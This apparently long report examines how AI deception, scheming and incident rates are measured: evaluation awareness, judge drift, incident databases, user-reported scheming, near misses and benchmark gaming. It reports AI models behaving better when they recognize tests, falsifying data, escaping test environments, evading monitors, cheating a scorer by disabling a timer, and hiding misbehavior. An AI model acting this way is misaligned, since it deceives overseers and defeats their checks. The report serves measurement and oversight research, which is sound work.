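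| Share of tests recognized | True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8% |
| 60% | 10% | 4% |
| 90% | 10% | 1% |

Recognition does seem to be getting more common. Apollo found that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples. In its later tests of Astra, the rate was 41% at a high reasoning setting, against 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and 51% at the maximum. (The 14% isn't strictly comparable, since Apollo's tests had changed.)

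Those figures are why Apollo was cautious about one result in the Astra system card. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs (17 of 10,000), compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol (36 of 100). If Astra recognized this test as often as it recognized Apollo's tests in general, its true rate could be as high as about 41%, above Sol's measured rate. That is unlikely, but the numbers alone don't rule it out. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

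Awareness doesn't always improve behavior. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes an initial finding that GPT-5 deceived less where it showed more awareness. A closer look showed that this pattern came from differences between test settings, some of which produced both more awareness and less deception. Within a setting, awareness and deception had no consistent relationship.

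Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked forbidden targets in some simulated hacking exercises, but its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might not be real. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly identifies as fake, the test overstates the danger. The institute is running further experiments on this, and notes that models from other companies have attacked real systems after wrongly declaring them simulated.

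### Correcting for awareness

The simplest correction is to drop the runs in which the model mentions a test. OpenAI did this with its simulated coding tasks, and Astra's advantage over Sol grew slightly, from 53% fewer serious flags to 57%. In the earlier example, the correction recovers the true rate of 10% if the model mentions every test it recognizes, because the model misbehaves in 4 of the 40 remaining runs. If it mentions only half of the tests it recognizes, 70 runs remain and the corrected rate is 5.7%.

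Dropping runs also fails if the most tempting tests are the easiest to recognize. Suppose that 60 of 100 scenarios are blatant, and the model would misbehave in nine of them if it didn't recognize them as tests. The other 40 are subtle, and it misbehaves in one. The true rate is 10%, but dropping the 60 blatant scenarios gives a rate of one in 40, or 2.5%. This problem seems likely in practice, since test designers often make a temptation stand out so that the model will encounter it.

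Another approach is to make the tests more realistic. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote scenarios and added a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. These changes cut how often Claude models mentioned a test by a median of 47%. Some clues that a scenario is a test have to stay. For example, a scenario that tests whether a model abuses unusual authority has to give it that authority. The more realistic versions also hid the temptations among mundane material, and several models apparently missed them. Their scores for taking drastic action unasked then fell, which readers could easily mistake for better behavior.

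Researchers can avoid inventing a scenario by regenerating the end of a real conversation. In OpenAI's version, Astra mentioned a test in 9.6% of the coding tasks, far less than in Apollo's tests but far more than the 0.76% in the original traffic. A judge shown a real run and a simulated one mistook the simulated one for real 43% of the time, compared with the 50% that perfect realism would give. In the ChatGPT simulation for GPT-5.6, the estimated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, which is accurate enough to notice a tripling but not to confirm a 10% decline. Rare behavior is also hard to catch this way because ordinary conversations seldom provide an opportunity for it.

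Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. They find a pattern of internal activity that goes with suspecting a test and subtract it while the model runs, a technique called steering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behavior on some of Anthropic's tests. According to Longterm Wiki, steering reduced how often it mentioned a test from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behavior rose to between 1% and 9%. This is good evidence that the original zero was too low, but the range is too wide to give a corrected rate. Steering can also disturb a model in other ways, which may account for some of the extra misbehavior. Outsiders can't use this method on a model whose internals are secret.

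*Deployment Awareness* treats the problem as less serious, because a misaligned model that recognizes most tests will still miss some. That helps show whether a model ever misbehaves. If a model would misbehave in 10% of tests but recognizes 99% of them and behaves well in those, 10,000 runs should still produce about ten cases. But the measured rate would be 0.1% instead of 10%, and a small change in the share of tests recognized could double or halve it. A cautious model might also behave well whenever it suspected a test, even if it was unsure.

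### New scenarios and new judges

Deception rates are even more sensitive than capability scores to changes in the test. The difficulty of a coding task limits the effect of rewording it, but a deception test measures a model's reaction to a situation, and one sentence can change that situation. When Apollo ran its data-labeling task another 20,000 times with an explanation of the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing.

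Adding scenarios can therefore create a break in the series even if nobody makes an error. Petri 2.0 added 70 scenarios to the existing 111. If a model deceived users in 10% of the old scenarios and 2% of the new ones, its overall rate would drop from 10% to 6.9% on the day of the update. OpenAI tested for a related kind of misbehavior in early September 2026 and found that Sol tried to get around a blocked command in 5% of runs. After OpenAI slightly updated the test later that month, the same model's rate was 7.3%, close to a 50% increase.

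A new judge has the same effect. Suppose that three judges give a model average deception scores of 0.10, 0.16 and 0.22, for an overall score of 0.16. If the company behind the strictest judge withdraws it and the replacement gives 0.13, the overall score falls to 0.13, an apparent improvement of 19% even though the model hasn't changed. Judge models come from the same companies as the models under test and go out of date just as quickly, so any series that lasts a few years will probably have several new judges.

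OpenAI's rates of serious misbehavior in coding work can't be read as one series, because OpenAI changed the simulation, the severity levels and the categories between its April and September cards. The rate was 0.01% for GPT-5.5 in the April card, then 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.063% for Astra in the September card. Some of the more than thirteenfold rise from GPT-5.5 to Sol is real, because OpenAI also found Sol worse in a direct comparison, but nobody can tell how much.

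Judges can also apply different standards. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model sometimes attempted misconduct and then admitted it. The test's own grader still counted this against the model, but the general monitor often did not. OpenAI reasonably dropped the test until it could fix the mismatch, but that ended the series.

Whoever keeps the series can correct for judge drift by having each new judge score old transcripts, including those from models that no longer exist. Capability tests mostly lack an equivalent remedy. The keepers could store a few thousand transcripts, have people label several hundred, and run every new judge on the whole collection. If a new judge flags 20% less deception than the old one in the same transcripts, they know how much of the next drop to discount. A judge with downloadable weights would also help, because no company could withdraw it.

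### Better behavior or worse measurement

The evidence for real improvement is fairly good for everyday deception. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, which should lead it to make fewer false claims. Astra did better than Sol in both simulated traffic and invented tests, and it still did better when runs that mention a test were excluded. It also did better on some other new tests of misbehavior that OpenAI built after Astra's training had finished.

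The argument that measurement is failing is strongest for rare and serious deception. Tests for it need unusual situations, which models tend to recognize as tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) point out in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of such tests. Monitors are also weakening. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. If a monitor's recall dropped from 84% to 42%, the flagged share in the earlier example would fall from 4.3% to 2.6% with no change in behavior. The newsletter Transformer reasonably calls the combination of these trends worrying.

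Both explanations could be partly right for the same model. One way to tell them apart is to compare the deception rate forecast before release with the rate in real traffic afterward. If test results kept improving while deception in traffic stayed level, the tests would be failing to track it. OpenAI could make this comparison with every release if it kept its simulation unchanged for long enough. Counts of deceptive behavior reported by users would provide a rougher check from outside the company.

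Auditing methods can also be tested on models deliberately trained to misbehave. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of the others. NOAA checks its analyzer in a similar way, by running tanks of known gas through it every day. Repeating the test with each generation of models would show whether the method was losing sensitivity. So far the test covers only models that Anthropic's researchers hadn't trained to hide what they were doing. Hidden sabotage is the case that worries people most, and the test can't show much about it until someone plants models that conceal their behavior.

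A public series might best count only false statements that models make about their own actions, such as claiming to have run a test or opened a file. A program can check these claims against the log, and a judge model is needed only to find them. The count doesn't require a theory of what the model believes or access to its chain of thought. It would miss subtler deception, and the sample should come from real work because a model could still behave better if it recognized that it was being evaluated. Skeptics could repeat the count if companies released a random sample of logs with private details removed.

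## Counts of AI incidents

The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study said that AI doing harm in the real world would worry them, but that AI solving new mathematics problems hardly would. They therefore have most reason to watch counts of AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. Several organizations publish such counts, and the counts are rising. But they can also rise because more people use AI or because more people report incidents.

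### How three organizations count

Volunteers submit news articles, court filings and other documents to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors combine those about the same event into one numbered incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they come across, so the incident count depends partly on what a fairly small group of people happens to read.

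The AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Its intake has since sped up. Its incident numbering rose from 1253 at the end of the period covered by Atherton's autumn *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) to 1828 by mid-November 2026, or about 575 additions in a little over a year.

Editors number an incident when they add it, which can be years after it happened. One of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 is a wrongful arrest from 2021. Fake election videos in Kosovo prompted a search through older local news, which produced a cluster of Kosovo incidents (Atherton, 2026). In the *AI Incident Roundup* for those months, the editor Daniel Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

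The database took in fewer reports in 2022. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, attribute the dip to data collection rather than to fewer incidents. TIME has reported growth of 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, some of which may be recovery from that dip. Totals for past years also keep changing, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), so the newest year on any chart is incomplete.

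The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, automates the whole process in its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models label each group as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to an incident) or neither. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports 435 incidents a month at the start of 2026 and an average above 300 in recent months, roughly ten times the AIID's rate in 2025. With hazards included, the OECD's total rose from about 17,629 in mid-September 2026 to about 18,935 on 10 November, or 23 a day.

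Part of the difference comes from double counting. The OECD's software processes news in four-day windows, so a story that newspapers cover again a week later can become a second entry. The monitor also includes things that aren't events. On 10 November its new entries included a forecast of job losses in Germany over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-center parts. Another entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), summarizes another organization's incident count.

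MIT's tracker uses language models to sort the AIID's reports by five classification schemes, such as the type of risk, and collects no incidents of its own. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with two experts on ten incidents, which is too few to establish much. According to MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, fraud and false information have grown as shares of the total since 2022, while the share blamed on AI's lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. These are shares of what contributors submitted, so a large increase in deepfake stories would lower the share of capability failures even if such failures became more common.

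### Reporting, use and harm

All these counts mix together three quantities:

recorded incidents = reporting propensity × exposure × harm per use

Reporting propensity is the share of actual incidents that someone notices and records. Exposure is the amount of AI use in which the harm could occur. People who ask whether AI is becoming more dangerous usually want to know the harm per use.

Suppose records triple in a year, while reporting rises 1.5-fold and use rises fourfold. Since 3 = 1.5 × 4 × 0.5, harm per use has halved. Total harm has still doubled, because people use AI four times as much. The same tripling could also come about in other ways:

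| Records | Reporting propensity | Use | Harm per use | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×3 | ×1.5 | ×4 | ×0.5 | ×2 |
| ×3 | ×1 | ×1.5 | ×2 | ×3 |
| ×3 | ×3 | ×2 | ×0.5 | ×1 |

The AI Incident Database (AIID) count was 1.55 times as high in 2025 as in 2024. If the relevant use of AI tripled over that year, recorded incidents per use fell by about half. That could mean that AI became safer or that the database missed a larger share of incidents, and nobody could tell which from the count alone.

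Mengesha and colleagues break reporting propensity into six filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize that AI was involved, record it and report it. Then the people who run the database have to pick up the report and decide that it fits their definition. If each filter let through 70% of the incidents that reached it, the database would record about 12% of all incidents. At 80% per filter, it would record about 26%, so the count would more than double even if the number of actual incidents stayed the same.

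Epidemiologists estimate how many cases they are missing by checking how much two independent lists overlap. Suppose one list contains 100 AI incidents and another contains 80, with 20 on both. The second list includes 20 of the first list's 100, so it probably includes about a fifth of all incidents, which implies a total of about 400. If both lists rely on the same newspapers, they will overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate will be too low. The AIID and the OECD monitor probably share many sources, so it would be better to compare lists with different sources, such as hospital records and user complaints.

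Exposure can be even harder to define. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls driverless cars the one field where the problem largely doesn't exist, because regulators can count both crashes and miles. A hospital could count an AI system's outputs, the decisions clinicians made with its help, or the patient visits during which it was running. The choice can reverse a trend. If a hospital's software starts producing ten times as many risk scores for the same number of patients, and harms rise by half, harm per score falls by 85% while harm per patient rises by 50%.

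### A method that can decline to answer

Mengesha and colleagues try to separate the factors, starting with a template question: among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk events] per [timeframe]? In their main example, Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

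The analyst then estimates exposure and total harm separately for two periods, using the best evidence available. An authoritative source, such as a registry of crashes, gives the most confidence. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources, such as surveys and web traffic, and if those are lacking too, asks experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst abstains. The weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the result, which is one of four trajectories:

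| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the evidence can't establish either trend, the answer is "unclassifiable".

No public source counts the conversations in the example. But OpenAI has said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues scaled this up to all US chatbot users and estimated about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. From OpenAI's published tests, they estimated that ChatGPT's response was undesirable about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. Combining these figures, they estimated about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

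Harm therefore rose by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell to a little over half its earlier level. (The paper gives 0.55, but prints the division with the numerator and denominator swapped.) The classification is Mitigating, with medium confidence. The paper's program, which allowed for errors of about a factor of 2 in harm and 1.5 in exposure, gave weights of 58.6% to Mitigating, 31.6% to unclassifiable and 9.8% to Escalating.

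This is much more informative than a raw count, but the result depends heavily on one company's data. Harm per conversation in this example is the share of undesirable responses in OpenAI's own tests, which used deliberately challenging conversations. That share averaged 60% in 2024 and 33% in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues applied it to every chatbot, including character apps that are popular with teenagers and designed to agree with them. If those apps improved less than ChatGPT did, the true fall was smaller.

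The incident databases recorded almost none of these conversations. Mengesha and colleagues found 8 matching entries in the OECD monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about chatbots, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Their estimate of the harm recorded in the AIID rose from 2 instances to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because of two general stories, one of them about OpenAI's own statement.

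The method worked less well for deliberate misuse. It could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and few people report failed attempts. This is a serious gap, since these harms are among those that worry people most. Still, skeptics have more reason to trust the method because it sometimes returns no answer instead of always finding a trend.

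### Checking a database against mandatory reports

News-based counts can be checked directly for driverless cars, because California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the AIID alone would have shown the same trends as the state's records.

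They borrowed the idea of phases from epidemic monitoring. A program assigned each month to one of six phases, ranging from no recorded incidents, through rare occurrence and rapid expansion, to a persistent problem that may or may not be under control. It did this once with the AIID's incidents and once with California's collisions. The two phases matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa expresses this on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

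κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The monthly counts themselves had a correlation of only 0.123. Delays in news coverage don't explain this. Abraham and colleagues tried shifting one series in time, and the best shift, two months, raised the correlation only to 0.199, which could still be due to chance. The AIID also showed no sign of the changes in California's records in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023.

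The test was hard to pass because the AIID had only 75 driverless-car incidents in more than ten years. It had none in 54% of the months compared, while California had collisions in every month, so the phases could have matched in at most 46% of months. A comparison by year might have matched better. The paper also counts 85 months between January 2019 and February 2025, a period that contains 74, so the calculation needs checking. Even so, a count that performs this badly for driverless-car crashes probably does no better for fabricated references or biased hiring software, because journalists cover those crashes more eagerly than most AI failures.

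Abraham and colleagues also divided incidents by miles driven. The raw count was flat while the rate per million miles appeared to fall, and they concluded that more driving rather than worse safety accounted for the incidents. This is plausible, but the fall in the rate could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

Abraham and colleagues propose that experts, rather than a program, interpret the database. They read the AIID's reports and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first incident in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's exit in 2023. These choices look sensible, but the researchers already knew how events had turned out. In a fairer test, a panel that had never seen the state's records would read the database and commit to its judgments before they were compared with those records.

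### User reports of scheming

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, looks for incidents that never reach the news. For *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), its researchers searched the social network X for posts in which users shared a conversation with an AI system, usually as a screenshot, and described something alarming. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what users or developers want. They also count "scheming-related" behavior, such as an agent deleting files it was told to leave alone.

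The incident count draws on about 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026. A cheap language model kept 183,420 of them, and a better one scored those from 0 to 9. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents that scored at least 5. The monthly count rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of 1.7, and the number of negative posts about AI in general rose by a factor of 1.3.

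The same identity applies here. If the 1.7-fold rise in posts reflects a rise in reporting propensity, the product of the other two factors, agent use and harm per use, rose about 2.9-fold (4.9 ÷ 1.7). If use of AI agents doubled over the period, harm per use rose by about 40%. If use tripled, harm per use hardly changed, and if use grew fivefold, harm per use fell by about 40%. Shaffer Shane and colleagues give no figure for agent use. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins points out that the rise coincided with the launch of several more agentic models, so a large increase in use is quite likely.

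The 1.7 is also only a rough estimate of how much reporting rose. People post more about scheming when they use AI more, so dividing by both 1.7 and the growth in use partly corrects for the same thing twice. But programmers who run agents may be much more willing to post screenshots than people who chat with a bot, in which case reporting rose more than 1.7-fold.

The columnist Satyen K. Bordoloi complains that the CLTR paper relies more on its language than on its data. The complaint is partly fair, because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, a score that allows for partial evidence, minor misbehavior or some doubt about credibility. None scored 9 and one scored 8. In that one, an agent offered some code to a widely used software project, and when the volunteer in charge rejected it, the agent published a blog post shaming that person. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list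 compiled with more care, has only 44 entries. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its instructions and deceived someone about it.

The count may include many false alarms, since the researchers checked the scoring model on only 52 posts. If the model wrongly passed one post in a thousand, about 180 of the 895 posts that scored 5 or more would be false alarms. But a steady rate of false alarms makes any percentage change look smaller, as in the earlier example of OpenAI's monitor. Ignoring duplicates, false alarms would account for about 31 of the first month's 65 incidents and 53 of the last month's 319. Removing them would leave 34 and 266, a nearly eightfold rise instead of a fivefold one.

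CLTR now runs a continuing count, the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. It recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) called July's count a record. But the earlier paper had found 319 incidents in the month or so to mid-March, so either July wasn't a record or the method had changed. IT之家 also gives a total of 1,664 for 2026. If that is right, June was well below the average for the earlier months, and part of July's jump was a return to normal. News of runaway agents that summer may also have made people more likely to notice and post about their own.

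### What companies know and what the law will add

AI companies hold the largest collection of incidents. In September 2026, *Scoop* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had, for example, escaped a test environment or tried to get around a monitor (Mills, 2026). Many of these hadn't become public. Most weren't known to have caused harm, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehavior. In one such test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts, more than all the incidents in the AIID.

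Incidents often become public because of someone other than the developer. In the AIID's incident 1828, for example, Epoch AI disclosed in November that agents run by Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing firm, had tried to exploit weaknesses in Epoch's website. Epoch couldn't verify which models were involved and named none. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how other developers found similar incidents of their own only after OpenAI's agents had broken into another AI company's systems that summer.

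New laws will require some of this reporting. Mengesha and colleagues summarize who must report what. The deadlines for the two American laws come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), and the European deadline comes from Shaffer Shane and colleagues.

| Law | Who must report | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches, loss of control | 15 days |
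| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A handful of frontier developers | Much the same | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems; providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Serious incidents", narrowly defined | 2 to 15 days |

(In April 2026, Santoro expected the European duty to begin that August.)

These duties should lead to a larger and steadier share of the incidents they cover being reported, at least to regulators. The public will see much less, because none of the three laws requires regulators to publish individual reports, and European reports go to different authorities that have no duty to combine them. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymized, aggregated information every year from 2027, which could become the first official series of its kind. But Mengesha and colleagues doubt that current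 and planned laws will add much to the public data.

Many incidents will fall outside the laws. An escape attempt that harms nobody may not meet the legal threshold. Most companies that build products on frontier models have no duty to report under the American laws. Matias and Zhang are most concerned about models that anyone can download. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. When a criminal runs a downloaded model on private machines, no developer is monitoring it, so none can file a report.

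New reporting requirements will also create structural breaks in the counts. Suppose that 5% of some class of incidents became public before a law took effect, and that companies report 60% afterward. If use doubles over the same period and harm per use halves, total harm stays the same while recorded incidents rise twelvefold. The break may be spread over several years as companies learn the rules and regulators begin to enforce them. Its timing will also differ from place to place. Australia, for example, now plans to require rapid incident reporting, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government health website.

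The simplest remedy is to start a new series when a law takes effect and keep the old one running unchanged beside it. Every record should include when the incident happened, when it was reported, and whether a law required the report. Regulators could also ask companies for the number of hours their agents ran, as California asks for miles driven. Regulators could then calculate a rate as well as a count, and reporting the hours would be little extra work for companies, since they already measure agent use to bill for it.

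### Small harms and rare catastrophes

Even with perfect figures for harm per use, a skeptic could doubt that scams and invented court cases are evidence about the risk of losing control of AI. The risk people disagree about most concerns events that have never happened. Common harms and catastrophic risk need not rise and fall together. If companies fixed the everyday failures first, common harms could fall while the risk of catastrophe rose.

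At BP's oil refinery in Texas City, for example, injury rates were falling before an explosion killed 15 workers in March 2005. An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its industrial processes were safe. The injury rate mostly reflected accidents such as slips and falls, which have different causes from explosions.

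The usual reply comes from aviation, where investigators study near misses to prevent crashes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had descended too early because they misunderstood their clearance to land. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. In 1976 the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots report such mistakes confidentially and with some protection from penalties. NASA runs it so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that regulates them.

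United's near miss was a useful warning because it had the same cause as the later crash. By that standard, an agent that evades a monitor is relevant to loss of control, but a deepfake advertisement for a miracle cure isn't. Of the AIID's 148 additions from May to July 2026, Atherton put only 11 in the group for agents and cybersecurity. If these incidents, the most relevant to catastrophe, doubled to 22 while all the others fell by a tenth, the headline count would still fall slightly, to about 145.

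Aviation's example is a better argument for collecting near-miss reports than for counting them. NASA cautions that because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports about a problem doesn't show how common it is. To measure rates, airlines use flight recorders, which register every unstable approach whether or not the pilot reports it. The equivalent for AI would be automatic monitoring of agents' logs, which some developers already use to estimate rates of deception.

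Estimating the chance of a disaster from near misses also requires knowing what stopped them. Suppose that agents escape their test environments 1,000 times a year, and that each of two further barriers stops 99% of them. If the barriers fail independently, about 0.1 escapes a year will get through both. But if the skill that defeats the first barrier always defeats the second, about ten will. The expected number of disasters differs by a factor of 100, even though the number of escapes is the same. Aviation safeguards can fail together too, but a capable agent may look for a way past each barrier.

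A useful near-miss series would record how far each incident got and which barrier stopped it. METR already scores the 44 incidents on its list by how far the agent exceeded its instructions and how hard it tried to hide this. No agent in those incidents took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase the evidence. A first confirmed case of either would be better evidence of growing danger than another doubling of the total, and a skeptic could agree to that in advance.

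## Gaming, selective reporting and who keeps the record

Many errors in these series are accidents, but people also have reasons to want a particular number. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about the money supply, observed that statistical patterns tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. If a central bank targets one kind of money because it has tracked spending in the past, banks and their customers can switch to other kinds, and the targeted kind stops predicting spending. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

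The law doesn't explain how a measure fails, and for AI there are at least four ways:

- A developer trains its model on tasks similar to those in the test. The model improves more at those tasks than at others, so its score overstates its general ability.
- A model earns points without doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that scores it.
- Someone chooses which results to publish.
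- Someone chooses which measure to publicize.

People who select results or measures can mislead the public without publishing a single wrong number.

### Training on similar tasks

During 2025, leading models' time horizons went from about one hour to more than four. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay from the end of that year, points out that METR's suite had only 14 tasks in that range. The topics, mostly cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering, were public, so a company that wanted a longer horizon could have bought or generated practice problems on them.

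Suppose a model solves seven of the 14 tasks before such training and nine after it. Its odds of success rise from 1 to 1.8 (nine successes to five failures). With a β of 0.6, that doubles the horizon, which is equivalent to about seven months of progress at the long-run rate. METR fits its curve to all its tasks at once, which reduces the effect, but one or two extra successes could still move the estimate noticeably.

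METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was sensitive to which tasks were included. The model solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because the model failed every task between two and four hours. The essay suggests that there were only six of those, mostly cybersecurity contests, and that Anthropic may have avoided training on similar material because it could help attackers. If so, the horizon partly reflected Anthropic's training policy.

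The bias the essay describes would arise even if nobody had heard of METR, because companies already want their models to be good at programming and machine learning. The essay doesn't accuse anyone of training for the chart. In the replies, a METR employee showed that other curve shapes also give an exponential trend. A researcher who worked on the original time-horizon paper agreed that the limited number and range of tasks was among the main reasons people misread the chart. METR has since added tasks, but the newest models are usually near the top of the range, where there are the fewest tasks.

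The usual way to detect training on a test is to write new questions in the same style. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, but most of the leading ones did about as well as on the originals. This result is mildly reassuring, but the method detects only familiarity with particular questions. A model that had trained on thousands of cybersecurity contests would also do well on new ones, and its horizon would still overstate its ability at other work.

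Tests of behavior have the same problem. Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when companies report results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game the benchmarks.

### Cheating the scorer

In June 2025 METR reported that o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 runs on a set of research-engineering tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on its main set of software tasks. In one case, o3 was asked to speed up a piece of code. Instead, it found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, returned it, and disabled part of the timer.

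METR checks the records of each evaluation before publishing a time horizon. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then read the flagged runs and decide how to score them.

These checks can change a horizon a lot. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a machine-made summary of a METR report, says that 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. If that is right, and the share is the same at every task length, the true 50% horizon is the length at which the model appears to succeed 59.5% of the time (0.84 × 59.5% = 50%). With a β of 0.6, that length is about 0.64 doublings shorter than the apparent horizon, so an apparent horizon of ten hours would shrink to about 6.4 hours.

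Counting every cheat as a failure may be too harsh, since a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task honestly. METR could publish the horizon both ways. Neither figure would account for cheating that the reviewers missed, and if they missed more of it each year, horizons would appear to grow faster than they did. This worry is realistic, because METR's *Updates* page lists an October 2026 post on AI systems starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior. METR could test its reviewers by planting runs with known cheating among the others and publishing how many they caught.

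### Results that never appear

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of selective publication in AI testing. It examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by the votes of visitors, who compare answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. Singh and colleagues found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

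This practice raises scores even if all the versions are equally good. The best of 27 equally good versions will, on average, score about two standard errors too high by luck. If the standard error is 15 points, that is a gain of about 30 points. New votes after release would gradually remove this error, but they wouldn't help if a company tuned one version to please the voters and released another. Meta's entry, which it labeled experimental, reached second place in April 2025. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when the site added it.

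Singh and colleagues also found that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's votes, while 83 models with downloadable weights received about 30% combined. In an experiment, training on such data improved a model's results on a related test by up to 112%. The site's operators disputed some of the figures and said any company could submit more versions.

METR's series is less exposed to this. Its policy is to publish a model's horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate. But METR also warns against treating its chart as a complete record, because it can't test everything. An undated copy of its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon. There is no sign that METR left these models out because of their results, but without a set procedure for choosing which models to test, a suspicious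 reader can't rule that out.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* has a bigger gap. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and information for the report, and any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it. In a repeated survey, undisclosed withdrawals could create a false trend. If five companies had 2, 3, 4, 5 and 16 serious incidents, the average would be 6, but it would drop to 3.5 if the company with 16 withdrew. METR also acknowledged that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

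### Flattering measures

A company with several safety tests can publicize the one that its next model is bound to do better on. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to identify such tests. For each of dozens of models, they combined results on ordinary capability tests into one score, much as Epoch AI does for its index, and checked how closely safety scores correlated with it. For TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the correlation was about 0.8, so a company could announce that its new model was more truthful when it had mostly become more capable.

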